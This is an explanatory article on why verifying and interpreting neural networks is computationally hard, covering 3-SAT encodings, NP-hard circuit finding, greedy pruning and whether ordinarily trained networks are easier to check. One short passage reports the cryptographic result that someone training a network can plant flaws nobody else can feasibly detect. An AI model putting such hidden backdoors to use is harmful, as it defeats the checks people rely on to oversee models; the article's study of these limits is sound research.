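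One of those other problems is a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which is easy to build into a network. The goal is to make each variable true or false so that every condition in a list holds, such as "a or b or not c". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A neuron that computes c − a − b, and turns negative sums into zero, has an activation of 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network has a similar neuron for each condition. It also has two neurons for each variable, whose combined contribution is zero only when the variable is exactly 0 or 1. The network's output is the sum of these contributions, none of which can be negative, so it can reach zero only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always work out a network's lowest possible output could therefore solve these puzzles.

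Until recently, researchers used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, to argue that many other problems also take exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents one of the two refutations of the hypothesis from October 2026, which a Claude model found without human input. Arguments that verification must take exponential time can therefore no longer rely on the hypothesis, although the proof of NP-hardness still stands because it never depended on it.

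The refutation doesn't make verification easier in practice. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store.

Finding circuits is also hard. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showed in 2025 that many versions of the problem are NP-hard or worse, and that some are hard even to solve approximately. In one version, the task is to find the smallest set of neurons that reproduces a network's answer on its own. A network of 100 neurons has about 17 trillion sets of ten.

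Much of the difficulty comes from looking for the best explanation when a good one would be enough. A researcher can find a good one much more easily by removing neurons one at a time, keeping each removal that leaves the answer unchanged, until no other single neuron can be removed. This takes at most about 5,000 tests, though a circuit smaller than the one that remains may exist.

Other kinds of model share this difficulty. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Pérez and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem of finding the smallest set of facts about an input that guarantees the system's answer. The problem is harder for neural networks than for decision trees, but it is NP-hard even for decision trees, which people usually regard as readable.

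Cryptographers have a stronger result. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as they believe, someone who trains a network can plant some kinds of flaw in it that nobody else can feasibly detect.

### Networks that ordinary training produces

All these results concern the worst case. NP-hardness means that no quick method works for every network, assuming that P and NP differ, but a particular network may still be easy to verify. The network that encodes a 3-SAT puzzle is hard to verify because somebody designed it that way, and a planted flaw is undetectable because somebody used cryptography to hide it. There is no obvious reason why gradient training on pictures or text would produce either.

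Ordinary programs show that a worst-case result may matter little. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will crash. This problem is worse than NP-hard, since extra time doesn't help. Claude nevertheless proved that code from 123 libraries won't crash on inputs of up to 64 megabytes. Programmers write code in pieces they can reason about, and a proof can follow the same reasoning.

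A trained network has less structure for a proof to follow, because nobody arranged its parts for people to reason about. Some networks have usable structure anyway, such as the one that adds hours on a 113-hour clock. Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify by penalizing neurons that switch on or off when the input changes slightly, which leaves verification tools fewer cases to consider. This training has usually reduced accuracy somewhat.

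Experience with large networks is less encouraging. Verification tools cannot yet handle networks nearly as large as language models, and small unexplained remainders already cause trouble in a one-layer transformer. But these problems reflect present tools and training methods, and no theorem shows that ordinary training must produce networks that are hard to verify.
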